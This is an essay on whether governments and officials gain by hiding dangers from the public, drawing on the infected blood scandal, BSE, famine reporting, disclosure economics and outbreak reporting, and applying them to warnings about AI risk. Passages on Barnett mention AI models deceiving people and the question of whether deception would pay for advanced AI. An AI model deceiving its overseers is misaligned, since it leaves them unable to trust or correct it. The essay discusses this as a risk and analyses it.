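# Whether governments and societies have incentives to deceive their own populations about risks

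## What it means to deceive a population about a risk

Governments often know more than the public about a danger, and they do not always share it. In May 1983 officials at Britain's Department of Health and Social Security drafted a sentence for the Prime Minister to use in Parliament about AIDS, then a new and fatal disease. Newspapers had begun to report that people with haemophilia, whose blood does not clot properly, might catch it from the American blood products used to treat them. The officials wrote that there was "as yet no conclusive proof" of this, but added in an accompanying briefing note that the evidence suggested transmission by blood was likely. For the rest of the year, ministers used the sentence in letters, a press release and Parliament, and left out the addition. In *The Report* (2024), the Infected Blood Inquiry judged the sentence technically correct but indefensible,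 since the department itself thought that blood products probably did transmit AIDS. About 1,250 people in Britain with bleeding disorders caught HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, from their treatment, and three quarters of them have died.

Political scientists have studied official deception mostly in connection with war, economists have studied it in connection with famine, and public inquiries have looked at medicines and food. People trying to estimate the risk from advanced AI also need to know how often governments, or people inside them, deceive the public about a danger, and how often the deception allows a catastrophe that honesty would have prevented. Much of the disagreement among these groups comes from using the word "lying" for several different things.

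### Deception, lying, spin and concealment

In *Why Leaders Lie*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer defines deception as deliberately trying to keep others from the full truth as one understands it. He contrasts it with truth telling, which is a serious effort to report the relevant facts fairly. A deceiver can lie, by saying something he knows or suspects to be false in the hope that others will believe it; spin, by stressing the facts that suit him and playing down the ones that don't; or conceal, by withholding information that would weaken his position. As an example of concealment, Mearsheimer cites the months before the Iraq War of 2003, when the Bush administration was arguing that Osama bin Laden and Saddam Hussein were collaborating. The administration did not tell the public that two captured al-Qaeda figures had separately told American interrogators that bin Laden had considered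 an alliance with Saddam and decided against it.

Mearsheimer also counts it as lying when a speaker arranges true facts so that they imply something the speaker knows is false. This makes the 1983 sentence hard to classify, because it was literally true but left a false impression. The terms are easier to apply if lying covers only statements that the speaker believes are false. The 1983 sentence then counts as spin, and leaving out the rest of the briefing note counts as concealment.

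The United States Studies Centre's *What lies beneath* raises the objection that spin and concealment may just be subtler forms of lying, with the same result. This is largely right for a population facing a danger. Patients who wrongly think a medicine is safe face the same risk whether they were misled by a lie, spin or concealment. Counting only lies would also miss most of the evidence. Mearsheimer observes that leaders with a reason to deceive usually prefer spin and concealment, because nobody wants to be called a liar and lies are hard to tell without getting caught.

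He is more optimistic about the public's defences. He thinks people can protect themselves reasonably well against concealment by asking whether there is more to know, though he grants that they may not know what to ask. The 1983 affair is discouraging on this point. Baroness Masham asked in a parliamentary debate that July. A doctor in the department drafted a reply saying that there was no conclusive proof but that "the assumption is that such transmission may be possible", but the letter Masham received did not include that clause.

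### Error, secrecy and exaggeration

An official's knowledge of a danger is usually a probability. Suppose officials put the chance of some harm at *p* and try to make the public believe it is *q*. They are playing down the risk if *q* is below *p*, and engaging in threat inflation if *q* is above it. Honest error is a gap between *p* and the real danger, and officials can report *p* faithfully even when it is badly wrong. Mearsheimer draws the same distinction when he says he is concerned with truthfulness, not the truth.

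Arthur Bloom, the haemophilia specialist the department relied on most, told colleagues in October 1983 that patients did not need to stop using the commercial products. The Critic's *Infected blood and infected institutions* describes his record as a catastrophic series of misjudgements, which is a charge of error. The charge against the department is different, because its officials told the public less than they believed. Ignorance is a third case, though it is sometimes hard to tell from deception, as when a minister prefers not to ask about a risk. The Infected Blood Inquiry criticised ministers for a lack of curiosity.

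Foreign policy scholars have studied threat inflation more than the playing down of threats. Mearsheimer calls it fearmongering. In a review of the book, John Coffey, a former US State Department official, summarises the idea as leaders seeing an emerging threat and exaggerating it to rouse support for their policies. The Iraq War is again the standard example. On Mearsheimer's account, senior figures in the Bush administration falsely claimed to know with complete certainty that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They could have sincerely believed that the weapons existed and still deceived people about how sure they were. British officials in 1983 also misled people about the degree of certainty, but in the opposite direction, by holding a likely danger to a standard of conclusive proof.

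Lawful secrecy is also different from concealment. A government can withhold the design of a weapon and be open about withholding it. British lawmakers had to draw this line in a bill obliging public officials to tell the truth about public tragedies, which the House of Commons passed unanimously in 2026 (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). A dispute over spies delayed the bill until the government placed the intelligence services under the duty as well, with a "secure process" for information that could affect national security. According to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*, which describes the bill at its second reading in the House of Lords, it would also create a criminal offence of misleading the public. Lawful secrecy is generally tolerable when people know that officials are withholding something and someone independent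 can examine it, but classifying a document to hide a danger from the people exposed to it is concealment.

### Who deceives whom

"The government" is too coarse a term here because the people in a government want different things. A state, meaning a country that outlasts its rulers, has an interest in averting disasters. Its leaders share that interest but also have to stay in office for the next few years. Agencies have budgets and past decisions to defend. Reuters' *UK's infected blood scandal could, should have been avoided, inquiry finds* (2024) quotes the inquiry's chair, Brian Langstaff, who said the government hid the truth to "save face and to save expense".

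An agency can also fail to tell its own leaders about a risk. On 9 May 1983 Spence Galbraith, who directed the public body that tracked communicable diseases, sent the health department a paper. It recommended withdrawing all products made from blood donated in the United States after 1978 until the risk of AIDS was clearer. A departmental doctor thought this premature, and officials did not show the paper to ministers or the Chief Medical Officer.

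Local officials answer to superiors and may want to please them. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) studied the Chinese famine of 1959–61 and found that local officials competed to inflate reported grain yields because they knew what Mao wanted to hear. The figures misled the central government, which organised no systematic relief until two years after the famine began.

Companies often learn of a danger before any government does. Armour, a drug company, knew from July 1985 that a patient in Lewisham might have caught HIV from its heat-treated blood product, which was supposed to be safer. It did not report the case to the government until February 1986. The following month it wrote to the directors of haemophilia centres about the product without mentioning the patient, and the Infected Blood Inquiry called that letter misleading by omission.

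These divisions also mean that the person who makes a statement may not know what others in the institution know. Lord Trefgarne, the minister who signed one of the first letters containing the 1983 sentence, did not know why officials had dropped the caveat from his draft. The Critic concludes that some of those who repeated the sentence knew of the evidence behind the caveat and others may not have, so the dishonesty was collective and hard to attribute to individuals. An institution can therefore plainly deceive people even if a particular minister did not lie.

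### When deception enables a catastrophe

Plenty of official deception has no effect on whether a disaster happens. Catastrophe-enabling deception is deception without which a catastrophe would probably have been prevented or made much smaller, and three conditions have to hold:

1. Someone knew of the danger, or thought it likely.
2. The public, or the people with the power to act, were misled about it.
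3. The truth would probably have changed the outcome.

The third condition excludes many notorious cover-ups. In 1989 a crush killed 97 Liverpool supporters at Hillsborough, the Sheffield football stadium that the 2026 bill is named after. Police blamed the fans, and according to the UK Government's *Duty of Candour Fact Sheet*, they were already lying about the cause while the scale of the disaster was becoming apparent. The lies greatly harmed the families, but honesty at that point could not have prevented the crush.

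The department's own documents show that the contaminated blood affair meets the first two conditions, but the third takes more argument. A safer clotting product, cryoprecipitate, exposed patients to far fewer donors. Every director of a regional transfusion centre in England, Wales and Northern Ireland who was in post between 1982 and 1984 told the inquiry that they could have increased production quickly if asked. In June 1983 the Council of Europe recommended avoiding products made from large pools of donors wherever possible, and telling doctors and patients about the risk. The British government acted on neither recommendation. The inquiry concluded that the disaster as a whole could "largely, though not entirely" have been avoided.

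However, haemophilia specialists knew or should have known of the risk by the end of 1982, and many did not change their treatment. Britain had also failed for years to produce enough clotting products, so it imported riskier ones. A franker statement in Parliament would not have undone any of this, and it is hard to say how many infections the statement alone caused. The case that deception caused infections is clear only if the deception includes the wider silence toward patients. Most patients were not told what the department believed, and knowing it would have allowed them to ask for a different treatment.

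Economists can sometimes quantify the third condition. Kasahara estimates that grain exports explain 12% of the excess deaths in the Chinese famine, and that the increase from 1957 to 1959 in the share of the harvest the state took from farmers had an effect five times as large. If Beijing had responded to true harvest figures only by stopping exports, most of the victims would still have died, but most might have lived if it had also kept the state's share down.

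The British government's handling of mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), is a much more doubtful case of deception. For years ministers told the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 they announced that the disease had probably passed to humans, and by 2000 more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying of it. The public BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that the government "did not lie", and that it had believed the risk to humans was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist over-reaction. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* reports that the inquiry called this policy "sedation", and adds a second motive, protecting beef exports.

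Officials misled people, at least to a degree. The Independent reported that the BSE Inquiry criticised a cover-up in the first six months after the disease was discovered. After that the government did not conceal the accumulating science, but the inquiry found that some of its statements conveyed that BSE could not pass to humans at all. In the notation above, *p* was small and the public heard that *q* was zero. Candour might also have saved some lives. The people enforcing the protective measures never heard that human health might be at stake, and the inquiry thought the common belief that BSE was harmless to humans had made the measures less rigorous. But the case does not meet the first condition, because nobody in charge seems to have thought a human epidemic likely. The main failure was therefore an honest misjudgement, though officials also put a misleading spin on it.

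### Why it matters for AI, and four answers

Many estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe depend on whether people would act on warnings. Engineers at a company might see a system behave dangerously in tests, but the company would then have to tell a regulator or the public, and somebody would have to act in time. A forecaster who expects the warning to get through will put the risk lower than one who expects a company or a ministry to suppress it, even if they agree about the technology. Both can find support in the record of AI companies and governments so far. Legislators have started to treat this as a problem of deception. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, which must be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Many people who worry about AI have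 far larger disasters in mind, including ones that would also kill the people who hid the risk. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the law forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it lets companies redact what they publish if they justify the redactions.

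The incentive argument for honesty starts from that possibility. According to this argument, deception that enables a catastrophe is rare because the deceivers would suffer along with everyone else (shared fate) and would run a high risk of being found out by the public or by someone able to act (exposure). Critics answer that individual officials often gain by hiding a danger, since they escape blame and expense now and the harm comes later or falls on other people. Others think governments mislead people to steer them, either by exaggerating a threat to win support for a policy, which is Mearsheimer's main concern, or by playing one down to keep people calm. Still others think leaders are often misinformed themselves and pass on in good faith the false picture their subordinates gave them.

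## The case that governments would rarely deceive people into a catastrophe

Parts of the argument that governments have an incentive to be honest appear in political science on why democracies avoid foolish wars, in public health advice about epidemics, in the economics of disclosure and in online debates about AI, though no single text sets out the whole argument. It relies on self-interest, assuming only that officials want to stay alive and keep their jobs, not that they are good people.

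### The premises and who holds them

The simplest premise is that leaders share the danger. A president who hides an approaching pandemic can catch the disease, and would die in any catastrophe that killed everyone. *Untied Hands*, by the political scientist Dan Reiter (2025), offers some evidence that leaders take such dangers seriously, though it is about war, not honesty. Reiter argues that states prefer to keep a way to back down because the wrong war could be catastrophic, and that this helps explain why crises almost never escalate into wars by accident. He disputes the common view that states deliberately make backing down hard so that others will believe their threats.

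However, a leader can avoid a disaster and still mislead the public about how. History News Network's *When Do Leaders Fearmonger?* reports that President Kennedy and his advisers denied making a deal with the Soviet Union over the Cuban missile crisis, both at the time and afterwards.

The World Health Organization's *Outbreak communication guidelines* (2005) told governments that news of an outbreak is "almost impossible to keep hidden from the public". According to the guidelines, people overestimate a risk when officials withhold information, and the news frightens them more the longer officials wait to announce it, especially if an outsider does so first. The guidelines also say that panic is rare, especially when officials have been candid, and that economies recover faster when the government has been open. If all this is right, officials who hide an outbreak to keep people calm or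 protect trade usually don't achieve that aim.

But WHO wrote the guidelines because poor communication had repeatedly delayed outbreak control, and it lists pride, embarrassment and fear of blame among the reasons officials are not candid. The guidelines are therefore better evidence that candour benefits governments than that officials know it does. Outbreaks are also unusually hard to hide, because people fall ill in many places at once. Outsiders would find much less evidence of a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

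Rivals and journalists have their own reasons to expose a government. In *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, Reiter (2010) defends a theory of war that relies on this kind of accountability. Reiter and Allan Stam had found that democracies since 1815 were more likely than other states to win their wars, particularly the wars they started. They argue that elected leaders start only wars they are confident of winning because they will probably lose office if they are defeated, whereas an autocrat can survive a defeat by repressing those who object. By the same reasoning, an elected government should be more afraid than a dictatorship of a disaster it could have prevented. The economist Amartya Sen argued similarly that a free press and elections prevent famines.

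The last premise is that rulers need accurate information for themselves. Reiter thinks elected leaders get more of it, partly because open debate tests their plans and partly because their generals are less afraid to tell them unwelcome news. A government that punishes people for reporting a danger will soon stop hearing about dangers, as Beijing did when local officials inflated the harvest figures before the famine. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, expects honest AI advice to make good information easier to get.

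Reiter concedes that secrecy is a problem for his theory. Leaders sometimes plan a war in secret to keep a military advantage, and so miss out on debate that would have improved the decision. The same trade-off arises with any danger that a government has a legitimate reason to keep secret. Reiter also describes how Israel's civilian leaders, who knew too little about military affairs, relied uncritically on their generals before the 1982 war in Lebanon.

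### Barnett on an attentive society

In 2023, the writer Matthew Barnett made the closest argument about AI. He argued against "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the idea that society will overlook the risks of AI until it is too late, or will do little about them. In one such story, the public forgot serious AI incidents as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Barnett agreed with Stefan Schubert's objection that an oil spill does not make people expect many more, whereas harm from a new and rapidly improving technology would alarm them far more.

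Barnett thought events had already strengthened this objection. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, and many leading AI scientists had signed a statement that warned of extinction, all while AI had done little harm and had very little effect on the economy. Barnett expected the response to grow, because people think ahead and often listen to experts, and because AI would improve noticeably over years, so people would have time to study its failures. He estimated a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful AI models.

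This argument is more about attention and regulation than about honesty. Barnett had in mind deception by AI models, and a society can pay close attention to AI while companies or officials mislead it about what the models can do. Still, attention makes exposure more likely, because more reporters and legislators ask questions. A danger that grows in public view over several years is also harder to hide than one that appears overnight. Barnett contrasted his expectation with Eliezer Yudkowsky's older picture of a small team building a superhuman AI in a basement. If the most advanced systems were built in secret, Barnett's argument would be much less reassuring.

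Barnett was more confident that governments would act than that they would act well, and he worried about hasty, badly designed rules. He has also said he finds it hard to name a technology that society clearly regulates too little. A reader answered with synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities. Both are awkward counterexamples because a mistake in either field could be catastrophic.

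In a debate over how advanced AI systems would treat humans, Barnett also argued that people rarely put much effort into deceptive strategies because these usually don't benefit them. Societies have developed norms and institutions that punish deceivers, and if deception reliably worked, others would copy it until it became normal. His example was students cheating with ChatGPT, which works and has spread quickly. He expected schools to respond with measures such as supervised work in class.

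His opponent in the debate replied that most people never look for profitable deceptions because they care about the approval of people they respect. Someone who searched seriously for months would find opportunities to deceive with a negligible chance of being caught. The opponent knew a pathological liar who had become head of research at a major university.

Both of them think elaborate deception is uncommon, so its rarity cannot show who is right. But the reason it is rare matters for governments. If deception is rare because it fails, calculating politicians will avoid it too, but if it is rare because most people never consider it, a few unusual people in high office could do a lot of damage. Barnett's mechanism also relies on repetition. Schools can change their rules after a year of cheating, but that kind of correction is impossible after a deception that ends in extinction.

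### The decision as an inequality

These premises can be combined into one calculation. Suppose an official knows of a danger and can decide alone whether the public hears about it. Let *G* be her private gain from hiding it, such as a promotion or the survival of her programme. Hiding the danger raises the chance of a catastrophe by Δ, and *L* is what she personally would lose in that catastrophe. Let *e* be the chance of exposure and *F* the penalty she would then pay. If she cares only about herself, she conceals the danger only if

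*G* > Δ × *L* + *e* × *F*

The term Δ × *L* is shared fate, and *e* × *F* is the fear of exposure. The invented numbers below measure gains and losses in years of her salary.

| | Extinction-level danger | Local accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private gain from hiding it (*G*) | 2 | 2 |
| Added chance of the catastrophe (Δ) | 1% | 10% |
| Her own loss if it happens (*L*) | 500 | 1 |
| Chance of exposure (*e*) | 20% | 20% |
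| Penalty if exposed (*F*) | 5 | 5 |
| Total expected cost (Δ × *L* + *e* × *F*) | 5 + 1 = 6 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |
| Does hiding it pay? | No | Yes |

In the extinction case, *L* stands for her own life and the lives of her family, and it accounts for most of the expected cost. This shared-fate term alone is larger than her gain, so she would tell the truth even if she were certain of never being caught. In the accident case, such as a failing dam in a distant province, she hides the danger even though she is ten times as likely to cause a disaster. She would tell the truth only if the chance of exposure rose above 38% or the penalty rose above nine and a half years' salary. Britain's Hillsborough bill would raise the penalty by making it a criminal offence to mislead the public.

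However, shared fate deters the official less than it seems to in the extinction case. With the other numbers unchanged, she will still conceal the danger if she thinks doing so raises the chance of extinction by less than 0.2 percentage points. In a world of eight billion people, an increase of 0.2 points means 16 million expected deaths. Because she counts only her own death and her family's, she accepts a risk that almost anyone deciding on behalf of the public would reject. An official who cared even slightly about strangers would have a far lower threshold.

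The official's decision also depends on her own estimate of Δ, the chance of catastrophe if she stays silent minus the chance if she speaks, and that estimate may be wrong. She may put Δ close to zero because she thinks the danger is remote, or because she thinks the catastrophe is coming whatever she does. In the second case, even if she is very frightened, she has no selfish reason to speak.

When a dam bursts, there is usually an inquiry, which makes it more likely that any deception about the risk will be exposed. After an extinction nobody would be left to hold an inquiry, so only the prospect of being exposed beforehand can deter anyone from deceiving the public.

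*Limited Spin* (Maxey 2021) describes a debate over whether the public punishes leaders who mislead it. Reiter argued in 2012 that democracies expose leaders' lies and that the backlash outweighs any benefit, while others expect the public to defer to presidents on national security. Maxey ran three survey experiments on how Americans react when a president misleads them about military action. Both spin and outright lies produced a backlash, and support for the president's policy fell even when the operation succeeded. The reaction depended on partisanship, and Republican presidents who cared mainly about their own base had the most room to mislead.

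Yarhi-Milo and Ribar (2023), in *Who Punishes Leaders for Lying About the Use of Force?*, also found that willingness to punish a president for lying was widespread among voters. People with manipulative personalities were much less willing, and some did not punish the lie at all.

These experiments support the premise that exposure hurts a government, at least in the short term. They cannot show how likely exposure is, because the researchers told the participants about the deception. The experiments also concern wars, and voters may react differently to a health ministry that played down a disease.

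Officials respond to the penalty they expect, which may be smaller than the real one. According to History News Network, leaders who exaggerate a threat are convinced it is real, so they expect events to vindicate them and, failing that, count on good lawyers and powerful friends. Deception can also bring an unusually large gain. Schuessler (2010) argues in *The Deception Dividend*, against Reiter and Stam, that democratic leaders turn to deception when they feel drawn towards a war they cannot expect to win easily, because an honest debate about it would be contentious. His test case is Franklin Roosevelt's conduct before the United States entered the Second World War.

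### When silence gives the danger away

The inequality treats exposure as something that happens to the official, for example through a leak. But economists have found that the public can work out a secret without any leak. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this result in 1981, in work on sellers who know the quality of their goods. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) explains the mechanism, which economists call unravelling. Customers treat all silent firms alike, so the best of them gain by proving their quality, then the best of those that remain, and so on until only the worst are silent.

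The same reasoning applies to a government that knows about a danger. Suppose a ministry has measured the danger of a new technology on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 4 (catastrophic), and the public considers the four levels equally likely. The ministry wants the public's estimate of the danger to be as low as possible. It can publish its evidence, which anyone can check, or say nothing, but it cannot forge evidence.

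1. If the ministry kept quiet at every level, the public would learn nothing from its silence and would guess the average, 2.5. A ministry that had found level 1 or 2 would therefore do better to publish.
2. The public knows this, so it takes silence to mean level 3 or 4 and guesses 3.5. A ministry that had found level 3 now does better to publish too.
3. That leaves level 4. The public takes silence to mean the worst, and the ministry gains nothing by keeping quiet.

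The ministry ends up revealing the truth at every level, although it would have liked to hide most of them. This requires no journalist or whistleblower, only a public that wonders what the ministry has left out, as a customer might wonder about a salesman. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows one particular model having the lowest lifetime cost.

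Unravelling relies on the strong assumptions that publishing is easy, that the public can check the evidence, and that the scale of risk has a worst level. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, prove that full disclosure can break down on a scale with no end, because the last step of the argument depends on a worst case that nobody wants to be mistaken for. For dangers to a population, extinction is that worst case, so this assumption is not much of a problem here.

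The assumption about suspicion is more of a problem. Jin and colleagues tested it with 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess and the first player earned more for a high guess, so low numbers were bad news for the first player. In theory, the first player should report every number except perhaps a 1. In the experiment, first players reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time, but 2s only 44.5% of the time.

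Keeping quiet about a 2 made sense because the guessers were too trusting. When they heard nothing, guessers who received no feedback guessed about 2.25 on average. Guessers who learned the true number after every round grew more suspicious, and their average guess fell to about 1.9. The players who knew the number then disclosed more. Without feedback, and with each person in the same role throughout, there was no significant improvement over the rounds.

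People may therefore learn to distrust silence about things they encounter often, such as restaurant hygiene, although Jin and colleagues point out that many restaurants did not post their grades until they had to. People do not get 45 rounds of practice at interpreting a government's silence about an extinction-level danger.

### When nobody knows what the government knows

Unravelling also requires the public to know that the government has the information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. In its model, a manager can hide bad news by staying silent because investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

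This changes the outcome in the example. Suppose the public thinks there is only a 50% chance that the ministry has studied the technology. A ministry that has not studied it has nothing to publish and cannot prove its ignorance. Suppose also that an informed ministry publishes at levels 1 and 2 and keeps quiet at levels 3 and 4. When the public hears nothing, the chances are ½ that the ministry is ignorant, in which case the average danger is 2.5, ⅛ that it has found level 3 and ⅛ that it has found level 4. The public's best guess is

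(½ × 2.5 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 4) ÷ ¾ ≈ 2.83

A ministry that has found a level 3 danger keeps quiet, because publishing would raise the public's guess to 3. A ministry that has found a level 4 danger has even more reason to keep quiet, so the public ends up thinking that a catastrophic danger is only a little worse than average.

The public learns more if it believes the government is well informed. Once people think the chance that the ministry has done the study is above two thirds, a ministry at level 3 goes back to publishing. But a ministry at level 4, the most serious danger, never publishes in this model, because people who hear nothing always allow for the chance that the ministry doesn't know. Even if they are 90% sure that it has done the study, they guess a level of only about 3.5 when it stays silent.

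The 1983 statement about blood products fits this pattern. Officials thought the products probably transmitted AIDS, but the public could not tell this from the phrase "no conclusive proof", which a department with no evidence about AIDS could also have used.

Journalists can therefore help even when they cannot get the secret itself. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, presents a model in which firms withhold less when investors are more likely to find out whether the firm has received information. Suppose a reporter might discover that the ministry's study exists, but not what it found. If the public initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the ministry has done a study, a ministry at level 3 always does better to publish once the reporter's chance of success is more than one in three. At level 4 the ministry still keeps quiet, but if the reporter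 succeeds, the public can work out what the study found. Laws that require governments or companies to say which tests they have run could have a similar effect.

A government can get around this by not doing the study. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that sellers may choose not to gather data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. Reporters then have no study to uncover, and officials can truthfully say they have no evidence.

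Hummel and colleagues provide the best theoretical support for the incentive argument in these conditions. Unlike Dye, they allow the two sides' interests to overlap. A manager who only wants a high share price hides extremely bad news and discloses moderately bad news, as in the example. But a manager whose interests roughly match those of investors discloses the extreme news and withholds the moderate news. Officials who would die in a catastrophe are more like this second manager, because they too would want a strong response to an extreme danger. They might therefore disclose the worst news even when the public has no idea what the government knows.

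The analogy is only suggestive. Hummel and colleagues were writing about corporate earnings, and their prediction was still untested when they published it in 2017. The analogy also depends on what officials want the public to do. Officials who think public pressure would only hinder their own plan for dealing with the danger are not aligned in the relevant sense, even if they are as frightened as everyone else.

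### What the argument needs

The argument is strong only when several conditions hold together:

- The people who control the information would suffer badly from the catastrophe themselves, and they believe this.
- They think that disclosure would noticeably reduce the danger.
- If shared fate is not enough to deter them, exposure is likely before the catastrophe, and the penalty is one they cannot expect to escape.
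- If nobody leaks the secret, the public knows that the government has investigated, can check what it publishes, and treats silence as a bad sign.

A large asteroid heading for Earth would come close to meeting all of these conditions. It would kill the officials too, astronomers in many countries could see it for themselves, and governments would need a lot of help to deflect it. A contaminated medicine meets far fewer, because the officials who approve it may never take it and patients may not know that anyone has tested it.

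This argument may or may not apply to advanced AI. Engineers who discover that a model is dangerous might well die in the resulting catastrophe, which gives them a reason to disclose the danger, but they might also doubt that it will happen or think that a competitor will build the same system anyway. If the tests were internal, the public may not know to ask about the danger.

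## The case that officials gain by hiding dangers

Officials may hide a looming disaster to protect their own careers, even though the government will look worse if the public discovers the cover-up. *Environmental Cover-ups and the Bureaucracy*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, proposed this theory in March 2011, days after the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan began. The post points out that a government's decisions are made by the individuals in it. Suppose an official is responsible for a reactor that has an 80% chance of melting down. If it does, her career is over whatever she said beforehand, so she may as well keep quiet and hope it doesn't. She doesn't care about the government's long-run credibility, because by then she will have left. The post compares her to the head of a failing company who makes risky investments with the company's money because he will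 lose his job unless one of them pays off.

### A gamble with little to lose

The theory assumes that speaking up would also cost the official her job. With that assumption it fits the inequality from the previous section, in which she conceals the danger if

*G* > Δ × *L* + *e* × *F*

Say the rest of her career is worth ten years' salary to her. If she speaks up, she loses all of it, and if she keeps quiet, she has a 20% chance of keeping it. Her private gain from silence, *G*, is therefore 0.2 × 10 = 2 years' salary, the same as in the earlier table.

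The gamble mainly changes *F*, the penalty for exposure. If the reactor melts down, an inquiry may well discover what she knew, but she will already have lost her job, so dismissal adds no further penalty. If it doesn't melt down, few people will investigate. In the earlier example of a local accident, the penalty for exposure made up almost all of the expected cost of hiding the danger (1 out of 1.1). Without it, she risks a tenth of a year's salary to gain two years'. She would keep quiet even if the chance of a meltdown rose to 95%, because she would still gain half a year's salary. Threatening to dismiss officials who mislead the public cannot deter someone in her position, though threatening to prosecute them might.

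The risk of dying in the catastrophe still deters her from staying silent. *L*, her loss in the catastrophe, no longer includes her job, which she expects to lose either way, but it still includes her life. With the earlier figures for an extinction-level danger, her expected loss from silence would equal five years' salary, and her gain would equal two years' salary. The theory therefore explains the silence of an official who oversees the reactor from a distant capital better than that of one who lives next to it.

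Legal Planet gives no evidence for the theory, which applies best to the one person who will take the blame. An engineer who reports a fault to his manager makes the manager responsible for it. An official's career may also survive a disaster more easily if she warned the public, and if she expects that, staying silent is a much less attractive gamble.

### Aid and sanctions

Even leaders who have done nothing wrong and care about their citizens can have a reason to hide a danger. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) analyses the choice facing a government that finds evidence of an outbreak. If it reports the outbreak, it may get medical help, but other countries are likely to restrict trade with it. Malani and Laxminarayan model this as a signalling game, in which the government has private, imperfect evidence and other countries have to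 draw conclusions from what it does.

In an earlier version of the work, Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, set out the moves in order:

1. The WHO offers to help pay for disease surveillance, and the country decides how much of its own money to spend on it.
2. An outbreak may begin. The country's tests may detect it or miss it, and only the country sees the results.
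3. If a test is positive, the country decides whether to report it.
4. If the country reports, the WHO sends medical aid. At the same time, trading partners impose sanctions, meaning restrictions on trade and travel, to keep the disease out.
5. The outbreak either fades or grows into an epidemic that kills people at home and abroad. Medical aid makes an epidemic less likely.

The country reports only if the aid is worth at least as much to it as the sanctions would cost:

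*S* ≤ (*a* − *b*) × *Y*

Here *S* is the cost of the sanctions, *a* is the chance of an epidemic without aid, *b* is the chance with aid, and *Y* is what the country would lose in an epidemic, including the value it puts on its people's lives. Suppose aid would cut the chance of an epidemic from 30% to 10%, and an epidemic would cost the country the equivalent of $2 billion. The aid is then worth 0.2 × $2 billion, or $400 million. If sanctions would cost $800 million, the country keeps quiet.

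When Peru reported a cholera outbreak in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned its food. Malani and Laxminarayan estimate that Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity.

In the earlier inequality, the country's gain, *G*, is the sanctions it avoids, and the extra risk of an epidemic is Δ × *L*. The country faces no penalty if it is caught, because the WHO has no power to punish a country for hiding an outbreak, and other governments would find it politically awkward to punish one in the middle of an epidemic. The country also ignores deaths abroad.

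Some governments also put little weight on deaths among their own people. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, a first draft by Malani and Laxminarayan (2006), includes a term for how insensitive a government is to its people's welfare. A government that gave the losses from an epidemic only half their weight would value the aid in the example at $200 million, and much milder sanctions would be enough to make it hide the outbreak.

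The political scientist Catherine Worsnop argues in *Provoking Barriers* (2017) that trading partners cannot credibly promise not to overreact once an outbreak is public. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, 47 states imposed trade and travel restrictions against the advice of the WHO, which said they would not stop the disease. In *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (2016), Worsnop argues that governments used the restrictions as political cover to avoid losing support at home. A government therefore has good reason to expect harsh treatment if it reports an outbreak.

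### Suspicion, better tests and rumours

Trading partners sometimes impose sanctions on a country that has reported nothing, because they suspect it has missed or hidden an outbreak. Malani and Laxminarayan found that these sanctions encourage reporting, but better tests may not. The invented figures below, in millions of dollars, show why.

| | No suspicion | Strong suspicion | Strong suspicion, then a better test |
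|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of sanctions if the country reports | 800 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Cost of sanctions if it keeps quiet | 0 | 500 | 200 |
| Extra cost of reporting | 800 | 300 | 800 |
| Value of medical aid | 400 | 400 | 500 |
| Does reporting pay? | No | Yes | No |

A country under strong suspicion loses $500 million of trade even if it says nothing. Reporting costs it another $300 million, which is less than the aid is worth. In a real example from the 2006 draft, the United States banned poultry from every country with infected birds, although it mainly feared human infection and many of those countries had reported no human cases.

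As in the unravelling argument, people's distrust of silence makes staying silent less attractive. The draft proposes starting the unravelling by having the WHO offer to inspect any country's surveillance system and vouch for its negative results. Low-risk countries would accept first, to escape suspicion.

A better test makes a positive result more convincing, so trading partners react more harshly to a report. If they expect countries to report what they find, they are also more reassured when they hear nothing. In the table, the aid becomes more valuable too, because the WHO is less likely to waste it on a false alarm, but the extra cost of reporting rises by more. The country now gains by hiding a positive result, so it no longer reports honestly. The 2007 version adds that countries with better tests would spend less of their own money looking for disease, and that expected deaths could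 rise.

This finding depends on the details of the model. In the 2006 draft, more accurate tests made countries more willing to report, but trading partners in that version could not see how accurate the tests were and so could not adjust their sanctions. The safer conclusion is that good tests don't guarantee openness.

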